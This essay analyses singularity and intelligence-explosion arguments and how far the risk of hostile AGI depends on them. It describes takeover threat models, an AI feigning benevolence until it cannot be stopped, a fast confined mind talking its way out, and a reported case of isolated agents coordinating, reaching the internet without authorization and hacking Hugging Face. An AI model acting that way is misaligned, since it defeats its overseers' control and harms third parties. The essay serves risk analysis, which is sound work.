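# Technological singularity scenarios and the risk from hostile artificial general intelligence

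## What the singularity, the intelligence explosion and hostile AGI mean

A technological singularity is a point at which technical progress becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. In the best-known version, AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems until machines far exceed human ability. Many people who fear that AI could end human control of the world, or end humanity, have something like this sequence in mind. Others share the fear but think this sequence is unlikely. Assessing the danger therefore requires knowing how much of it depends on the runaway process, and loose vocabulary makes that harder to determine.

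People use the word "singularity" both loosely and in a much stricter mathematical sense. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects a year of technology executives' uses of the word. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, citing a surge of new businesses at Stripe and faster growth among them. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said humanity was only "in the foothills". In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, the Anthropic cofounder Clark (2026) meant that AI is speeding up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up. All of these claims could be true without any machine redesigning itself. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the mathematical sense,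 in which a singularity is a feature of a model whose curve rises to infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to follow the curve that far.

### From AGI to an explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, about as well as they do it. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Both definitions require breadth, so exceptional performance in one field satisfies neither. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put online 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Yet Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The threshold for superintelligence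 is partly a matter of choice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires a superintelligence to outperform large organizations of humans, a much higher standard than outperforming the best individual.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, with or without human help. A program rewriting its own code is one case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can also run through a whole research organization of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The process is recursive if the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term just as broadly, for anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. In *What "RSI" means*, the journalist Scribner (2026) reserves it for AI that builds better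 versions of itself without human guidance, and judges that "we're not there yet". By Ord's definition it has already started, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. This definition can be checked by comparing the new pace of progress with the old one. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the researchers they interviewed a different definition, exponential growth in ability that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. Exponential growth alone is a weak test, because Genewein and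 colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power after allowing for more efficient software, already grows about tenfold a year.

Two further terms describe how AI progress unfolds, whatever its cause. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a large jump in ability between one system and the next. Either can happen without the other, since a fast takeoff could consist of many small steps, and progress could level off right after a large jump.

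Machine intelligence could jump abruptly without self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build one far beyond it for twice the money. (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, includes the remark.) If Good was right, the jump would come from a bigger budget, with human engineers doing all the design.

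Self-improvement also does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier feedback loop in which better computer chips run better design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Decades of this have not compressed years of progress into months. A loop can even run forever and achieve rather little. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a system's score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before (5, then 2.5, and so on). The total gain stays below 20 points no matter how many rounds follow.

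### Good's argument of 1965

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In 1951 Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, recounts. Good supplied a mechanism for the outstripping. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and expected later machines to be entirely the work of ultraintelligent ones. His argument has six steps:

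1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention humans need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

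Good did not spell out step 4, but Ord points out that the argument needs it. Step 3 is fairly secure, because the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the humans who designed it and so ought to be able to improve on their work. Step 5, however, does not follow from the first four. The machines could keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts, like the 10, 5 and 2.5 points above. Whether there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, as Good put it, depends on how large each gain is and how long each round takes, which are empirical questions.

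Step 6 links the explosion to the problem of control, although Barrat notes that people who quote the passage often drop its proviso that the machine be docile. The proviso applies to the first machine, which exists before any explosion starts. If that machine is not docile, humans already face something that surpasses them at every intellectual task and does not do as they wish, whether or not it ever builds a successor. Good's text therefore contains two dangers, an uncontrolled first machine and an intelligence explosion, and only the second depends on steps 4 and 5.

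Good's forecasts had a mixed record. He expected the first such machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems do run on neural networks. He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. He later changed his mind about the outcome. In a 1998 biographical note, a copy of which his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave to Barrat, Good wrote that "extinction" should probably replace the word "survival" in his claim about survival, because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. He made this remark in passing and did not develop the argument, but such competition can push people to deploy machines they do not control at any speed of progress.

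### What makes an AGI hostile

A hostile AGI is one that acts against human control or survival. Writers on the subject worry most about takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. A malicious system would aim to harm people as an end in itself, while an indifferent one would harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else. A system whose interests conflict with people's has a reason to act against them, because they might switch it off or because they want the same resources. None of this requires feelings or consciousness, only behavior that reliably steers toward some result.

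In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that an AI could endanger people through indifference, because human survival takes scarce resources for which the AI may have other uses. A superintelligent system might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some goal of its own, and people would die of the shortage. The paper also describes a conflict of interests. Since a system that humans destroy can no longer work toward its goals, an unsafe one might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss malice as a motive, arguing that robots that rebel out of resentment at their low status belong to science fiction because such resentment is a primate trait.

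Most writers on the risk use "hostile" to mean indifference or conflict rather than malice, with good reason, because these assume less. Malice requires a very particular aim, and no developer is known to be trying to build it. Indifference requires only that concern for people be missing or too weak. Conflict can arise from almost any aim that people could frustrate by shutting the system down, an idea called instrumental convergence. The objection that evil robots are absurd therefore applies only to malice. But describing which motives would be dangerous is not evidence that real systems will have them. Yudkowsky and colleagues also make their worst case conditional, writing that unsafe designs could cause extinction if someone developed them "to the point of an intelligence explosion". They rely on an explosion to explain how the system becomes strong enough, though not to explain its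 motives.

An AGI acting on its own is also different from a person misusing one. Two break-ins in 2026, both by systems well short of superintelligence, show the difference. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, independent security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI, as Scribner reports. AI did hacking work in both cases, but in the OpenAI break-in people had chosen the target. The remedies also differ, because perfect obedience would keep an AGI from turning on its users but wouldn't keep a would-be dictator from using it. An estimate of the risk from hostile AGI should include harms like the Hugging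 Face break-in and count misuse separately, although some cases, such as a person deliberately setting a destructive system loose, will fit both categories.

### How much risk would remain without an explosion?

If an intelligence explosion were impossible, how much of the risk would remain? The question has an exact form. Writing P for probability and reading the vertical bar as "given",

P(takeover) = P(explosion) × P(takeover | explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover | no explosion).

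An estimate of the total risk doesn't show how much of that risk depends on an intelligence explosion. To find that out, we need the probability of takeover both with and without an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that two assessors both put the total risk at 10% and the chance of an explosion at 50%. The first thinks takeover has a 20% chance if there is an explosion and none otherwise, while the second thinks it has a 10% chance either way. If both became convinced that explosions cannot happen, the first would lower the estimate to zero and the second would keep it at 10%.

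Doubts about an intelligence explosion affect only part of the sum. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and don't show that models are gaining the other skills that exponential self-improvement would need. If so, P(explosion) is low, but P(takeover | no explosion) could still have any value. Superintelligence would also remain possible, since recursive improvement is only one of the four routes to it that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are making AGI systems bigger, finding new kinds of AI, and combining large numbers of AI agents into collectives.

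There are also solid reasons to think an intelligence explosion would make takeover more likely. Ord lists several: AI abilities would advance faster than safety research and society's understanding, one unaligned system could corrupt all its successors, and larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. These are reasons to put P(takeover | explosion) above P(takeover | no explosion), but they do not establish how much higher it should be.

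The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. However, 182 researchers were invited, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

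An assessment can take the matter in this order:

1. Identify which singularity someone is claiming, because evidence for one version may be irrelevant to another.
2. Find the steps at which the classic argument for catastrophe relies on an intelligence explosion.
3. State the risk from systems of roughly human ability, with no explosion anywhere in the argument.
4. Include the slow ways of losing control, in which no single system ever seizes power.
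5. Check the argument against how current AI systems behave.
6. Model whether AI research can feed on itself, and under what conditions the process speeds up or dies out.
7. Judge how far AI research has been automated in practice.
8. Combine the estimates, and test whether they are independent of one another.
9. Compare the result with the risk from other technologies.
10. Decide what the assessment supports and what stays open.

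## Identify which singularity is being claimed

Writers have used "singularity" to mean a turning point in human life, the date at which an equation goes to infinity, the end of useful prediction, or a jump in economic growth. Only some of these accounts involve hostile machines. Later summaries tend to conflate these meanings, so the original texts are worth consulting.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam's memorial essay for his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress and changes in how people live seemed to be approaching some singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He did not record which of them chose the word. The sentence describes the growth of technology as a whole, driven by people, and does not mention thinking machines. In Fortune's *Can we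 survive technology* (1955), von Neumann worried that the industrial revolution had run out of geographical and political room, on a globe too small and too poorly organized for it. That danger comes from people with powerful tools. Turing is a better source for an early prediction of machines taking control.

### Machines that speed up their own hardware

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a feedback loop in which thinking machines speed up progress in computing. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* starts with a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in several fields, including computer science. He estimated that ten thousand copies would roughly match the world's computer scientists, whose work was halving the cost of computing about every four years. Adding that many artificial computer scientists would cut the halving time to two years. The same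 money would then buy more of them, which would shorten the halving time again.

The version most people quote works with speed instead of head count. Yudkowsky wrote it down in 1996, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers it the most compelling argument for expecting a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes 2 years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through their next two years of work in 1 calendar year, the two after that in 6 months, and so on. The total is

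2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time speed has doubled infinitely often.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of research. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The steps then last 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the whole series adds up to 8 years. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. Every step then lasts 2 years, and the programs only sustain Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power doubling every couple of years. Ord notes that Moore's law has required growing amounts of both labor and capital, which casts doubt on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research.

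The argument also assumes that the loop consists only of research. Chips must also be manufactured, and a factory does not run faster because its designers think faster. Suppose manufacturing adds a fixed six months to every doubling. The steps now take 2.5 years, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on. Because no step can take less than half a year, speed never becomes infinite. Ord proves that, in any loop that runs in separate rounds, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round, the generation time, shrinks toward zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Progress can still accelerate greatly without becoming infinite. Even with the six-month delay, ten doublings (a speedup of about a thousand) take nine years, compared with twenty at the old pace.

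The calculation also measures time from the day programs can do all of the research, so it can't be used to predict when that day will come.

Solomonoff's own model has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be computing power per dollar, *R* the rate of spending and *A* a constant. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

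In Solomonoff's model, money buys artificial researchers at the current price, and the more researchers there are, the faster the price falls. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys a machine community equal to the human one, and he calculated that capacity becomes infinite after 4.62 years. Spending a hundredth as much delays this only to 21.51 years. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He instead forecast at least hundredfold growth in about 11 years, at a spending level between those two. He worried about "future shock", and asked readers to imagine all the inventions of the previous century, from relativity and automobiles to fusion bombs and lasers, arriving in a single year. He hoped the machines would help by explaining each new technology and predicting its effects, and he did not discuss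 machines that work against people.

The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much a singularity depends on generous assumptions. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) first supposes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. Computer speed then goes to infinity at a fixed date, whereas it grows only exponentially if humans do all the work. Moravec called the first assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened it, the singularity disappeared only once speed grew no faster than in direct proportion to knowledge.

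Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduces the question to one exponent. If a quantity *x* grows at the rate *x* raised to the power *p*, any *p* above 1 gives a singularity. Starting from *x* = 1, the singularity arrives at time 1 when *p* is 2, at time 10 when *p* is 1.1 and at time 100 when *p* is 1.01. When *p* is exactly 1, it never arrives. Nobody could tell an exponent of 1 from 1.01 in real data about research, which is a good reason to distrust any confident claim that growth does or does not lead to a singularity.

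In a mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, who had derived something similar, objected that knowledge probably cannot keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people wastes effort. Another contributor complained that such exercises reinvent fifty years of growth economics. Both complaints are fair, but a simpler problem for assessing risk is that the equations have no term for the machines' goals.

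### Faster and smarter

In the 2, 1, ½ series, the researchers become faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Hutter calls a rapid growth of computing resources a speed explosion, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for intelligence that rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had earlier illustrated the difference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the two explosions as logically independent but thinks they would work particularly well together.

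Hutter extends the point to a society of minds that exist as software. If everything in their world, including the minds themselves, sped up by the same factor, they would notice no change. People outside would soon find the activity too fast to follow, and Hutter argues that it may eventually look like noise to them. It is a little odd to call this an intelligence explosion if neither the minds nor the people outside can observe it.

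People on the outside may face a more serious problem than observation. Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computing hardware, and an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. He finds the inward kind interesting but considers the outward kind a threat, since humans would soon be competing for resources with something that outclasses them. Because this threat comes from expansion, it would exist even if the computers never improved.

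### Vinge and the limit of prediction

Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of superhuman minds. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence". He argued that once such minds drive events, people must throw away their old models of the future. AI is one of his four possible routes to superhuman minds. The others are large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. An AGI that developers soon improve would therefore bring about Vinge's singularity, but so might any of the other routes. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

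Vinge's account deals with danger more directly than the other early ones. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that confining it would fail. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have a year to think for about every half minute of their time, and within a few of those years you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able, and competition would favor the unrestricted ones. He counted human extinction among the possible results.

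These arguments are hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction fails. If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, nobody can foresee that they will be hostile, and the unpredictability is no more evidence for extinction than for a golden age. The parts useful for a risk assessment are the two ordinary predictions, about confinement and competition. The first depends on a fast mind that wants to get out and the second on rivalry among humans, so neither requires a machine that designs its successor.

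### Curves from history

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has much more faith in forecasting. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In his account, technology in general grows more powerful because each generation of tools helps to make the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and later on workstations that worked out many of the details. His best-known data are about price. According to Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine*, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

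None of that required AGI. Machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence only at some later point on the curve. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred a form of growth that eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite time. Hostile machines hardly figure in his definition of the Singularity, because he expects people to combine their brains with computers, which leaves no clearly separate party to be hostile. His charts also call for caution. Hutter, who calls him a master of producing them, passes on a warning from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about how the data points are selected.

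The economist Robin Hanson sees a few sudden jumps in growth rather than Kurzweil's smooth curve. In *The Great Cycle Rule* he divides human history into modes of roughly exponential growth. The foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled about every thousand, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster again with industry. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson also observes that each transition took much less time than one doubling under the old mode, so the next would take well under fifteen years.

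His forecast is conditional. In a passage from his 2000 paper that appears in *A note on historical economic growth*, he says that a dramatic change within a century is hard to escape if one takes the model seriously and if the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Those are large assumptions to make from two transitions. The figures behind the forecast are also shaky. In the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had fitted an elaborate statistical model to the long-run record conceded that "the data are so bad" that the mathematics might not be any better than a verbal argument.

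The pattern does not identify a cause for the next jump. AGI is an obvious candidate, but the earlier jumps to farming and industry happened without it. Rapid growth also does not imply hostile AGI, although people would have far less time to notice and correct mistakes if the economy doubled in size each month.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that one can attack at particular points. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises, each with the rider "absent defeaters", are:

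1. People will create AI, within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

He supports premise 1 by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Premise 2 depends on how people build AI. A learning algorithm can usually be improved, but improving a brain simulation only makes it more faithful to the same brain. Premise 3 rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He expects the best objections to target this thesis, and he names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious way it could fail.

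Even if the thesis and all its premises are true, the process could be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which is the compression of years into months. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, reaching AI++ takes 49 generations. At a year per generation, that is about half a century, which still fits Chalmers's "within decades". At three months per generation, it is about twelve years.

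A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would be close to trivial. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people deciding against building AI+ or governments forbidding it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely.

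Some defeaters also involve hostile machines. Chalmers cannot rule out that artificial systems would cause the disaster that ends technical progress. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors because doing so would not be in their interest, and might stop anyone else from creating them. So even without an intelligence explosion, a hostile AGI could already have acted.

He expects disaster if a powerful AI+ with the wrong values ever exists, even if it values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence. As with Good's first machine, the danger exists before the explosion, since AI+ appears in premise 2 and the explosion only in premise 3.

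However, Chalmers distinguishes the ability that drives its own improvement from the abilities people care about. Programming skill might grow explosively while skill at persuasion or war lagged behind, and a takeover would presumably require some skill of the second kind. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together for the result to be interesting, but he leaves open how closely they are correlated.

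### Three loops in place of one

Good and Chalmers write as if a machine simply designs a better machine. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could advance. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which is roughly the process Solomonoff and Moravec had in mind. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more factories.

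The loops run at very different speeds. Training a leading model takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the work in the same order, software first and factories last.

They judge whether a loop would speed up over time by asking whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. If it does, each round finishes sooner than the last. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict, they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. The explosion they consider most likely to accelerate, the one involving all three, would also take the longest to start. Evidence that software research is running out of ideas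 would be a good argument against the software explosion, but not against the other two.

They say a software explosion would probably come first in the United States and favor the owners of chips and algorithms, while one that needs all three loops would spread power across the industrial base and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. After a software explosion, a hostile AGI might be brilliant and still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The production loop would build robots that could do those jobs.

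### Borrowed evidence

Yudkowsky was tired of seeing ideas about the singularity "mashed up into Singularity paste", so in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

- Accelerating change, Kurzweil's school: technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, which allow people to forecast when AI will arrive.
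- The event horizon, Vinge's school: minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it.
- The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself: smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence results.

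The three core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out any such forecast, and an intelligence explosion would have taken progress off the old curve long before then. Those two claims also conflict with each other, because saying that an AI will go on improving itself up to superintelligence is a prediction about what a smarter mind will do, which the event horizon claim rules out.

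The usual error is to use evidence for one school's claim to support another's, and even careful writers make it. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 largely because computer hardware was steadily improving, but that trend is evidence about when machines will be fast, not when they will be superhumanly intelligent. He partly recognized the problem, allowing that hardware might become very powerful without such intelligence ever emerging. Chalmers rejects extrapolation from hardware because he thinks software is the main bottleneck. Hutter presents the argument from computing speed, then adds Hanson's growth modes to show that growth has leaped before. It has, but a leap caused by farming is not evidence that programs can do chip research.

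Skeptics make the reverse mistake when they treat evidence against one version of the singularity as evidence against the others. The laws of physics probably rule out infinite computing speed, and with it the last stretch of Moravec's curve. That doesn't count against Vinge, Hanson or Chalmers, whose arguments don't require anything to become infinite. Ordinary economic growth this year is evidence that Hanson's next growth mode has not begun, but it is only weak evidence against a software explosion, which could start inside a few companies.

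The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What grows | What drives it | Does it need AGI? | What it implies about hostile machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, reported by Ulam | Technology, and change in human life | People | No | Nothing |
| Solomonoff | Research capacity and computing per dollar | Artificial computer scientists who make computing cheaper | Yes, at least within computer science | Nothing; the worry is future shock |
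| Moravec | Knowledge and computer speed | Computers that add to knowledge | Only computers that can do research | Nothing |
| Vinge | Intelligence, past the human level | AI, networks, interfaces or biology | No, AI is one route of four | They would be hard to confine, and extinction is possible |
| Kurzweil | The power of technology in general | Each generation of tools helps make the next | Not to begin with | Little, because people merge with machines |
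| Hanson, in *The Great Cycle Rule* | The economy | A new mode of growth, cause unknown | No, though AGI might be the cause | Nothing directly; people have less time to react |
| Chalmers | Intelligence, or any ability that feeds on itself | Systems that design better systems | Yes, in the main argument | Disaster if an AI+ has the wrong values, even before an explosion |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI capability | Loops in software, chip technology and chip production | AI that automates research, plus robots for production | Varies with how far machines still depend on people |

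Four questions will place a new claim somewhere in this table or show that it belongs in a new row.

1. What exactly is growing? "Progress" is not an answer. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* Hanson gave doubling times of roughly 70 years for population, 35 for consumption per person, 15 for scientific progress and 2 for computing power.
2. What makes it grow, and does the gain go back into whatever produced it? Without that return there is no feedback loop, however steep the curve.
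3. Does the claim need AGI, and does its author argue for AGI or assume it? The four-year sum assumes it on the first day.
4. If the claim is true, what would give a machine both a reason and the means to act against people?

The Collison brothers' announcement describes growth in business at Stripe, and it is unclear whether any of that gain goes back into building better AI. The claim does not require AGI, and it gives no machine a reason to turn against anyone. Even if the Collisons are entirely right about their customers, no one would have to change their estimate of the risk from hostile AGI.

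## Find where the classic argument relies on an intelligence explosion

The best-known account of how a machine could have both a reason and the means to act against people comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky drafted his version in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes, where it appeared as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Bostrom developed the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both expected an intelligence explosion. Splitting the argument into premises makes it easy to check whether it fails without one.

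| Premise | What it says | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal | Neither an explosion nor a discontinuity |
| 2. Power | Most goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power | Neither |
| 3. Lead | One system pulls far ahead of people and of every other system | Only a discontinuity, though both authors expect an explosion |
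| 4. Domination | That system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else | Neither, once the system is far ahead |
| 5. One attempt | People cannot learn from failure and try again | Only a discontinuity, and only in the premise's strong form |

If all five premises hold, the first system to get far ahead takes over unless its builders gave it the right goals on the first try. None of the premises strictly requires an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom use one as their main reason to believe the premise that one system gets far ahead. A reader who rejects the explosion therefore has to ask what else could give one system such a large lead.

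### Goals and power

Yudkowsky supports the goals premise by pointing to the variety of possible minds. All human minds share one basic design, and they are a tiny part of the range of minds that someone could build. Two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. People still expect other minds to resemble their own. Pulp magazine covers, for example, used to show insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if such aliens would be attracted to women. Bostrom calls the premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

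The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that writers on AI risk defend this possibility and then use it as though it showed that hostile AI is likely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's related point that human intentions and training methods will constrain the goals of real systems. The thesis does rule out the idea that any sufficiently clever machine must be good, and even skeptics tend to accept this. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge.

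The power premise is instrumental convergence, which covers more than avoiding shutdown. For example, an AI that wants only to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Power is useful for most goals, though there are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of power that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad (2026) disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

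The case for one subgoal can also fail while the others hold, and the case for self-improvement is one of the weaker ones. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, and so may see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. If Salib is right, an AI could have good reason to gather money and resist shutdown, but also good reason not to start an intelligence explosion. Such an AI would have dangerous motives, but there would be no explosion unless people started one.

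### How one system could pull ahead

Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a large lead is recursive self-improvement. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes his suggestion that an AI's intelligence could leap once its self-improvement passed a critical point. He compares this with nuclear fission. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", but nine years later physicists had a self-sustaining chain reaction.

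Yudkowsky also has an argument that involves no feedback. On a scale of intelligence from amoebas to humans, the range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. A system that improved steadily along that scale would spend a long time below the dot and then pass through it quickly. People would see a sudden jump even though the system had never sped up. This prediction has fared poorly. Collier points out in *More Was Possible* that AI systems have already spent plenty of time in the range that Yudkowsky expected them to cross almost at once.

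Bostrom put the speed of takeoff into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into improving AI systems, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the systems are to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow as the field attracts more money and researchers and as AI systems begin to contribute. He expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall, because developers who cannot find better algorithms can still add hardware or give a system more material to learn from. He uses the term "crossover" for the moment when AI systems supply most of the effort. After the crossover, any gain in a system's ability proportionally increases the effort going into its next improvement.

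An invented example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let human researchers supply 1 unit of effort and let AI systems supply *I* units when their intelligence is *I*, so that the crossover comes at *I* = 1. If one unit of effort takes *R* years to raise intelligence by one point, then

dI/dt = (1 + I) / R,

and the total effort, 1 + *I*, doubles every 0.69 × *R* years. If *R* is 10, that means a doubling every seven years, before the crossover and after it, which is no explosion. If *R* is a tenth of a year, the doubling time is 25 days. And if *R* starts at 10 and rises in proportion to total effort, intelligence creeps up by one point a decade however much the AI systems contribute. The crossover is therefore not enough for an explosion. Recalcitrance also has to be low, and it has to stay low.

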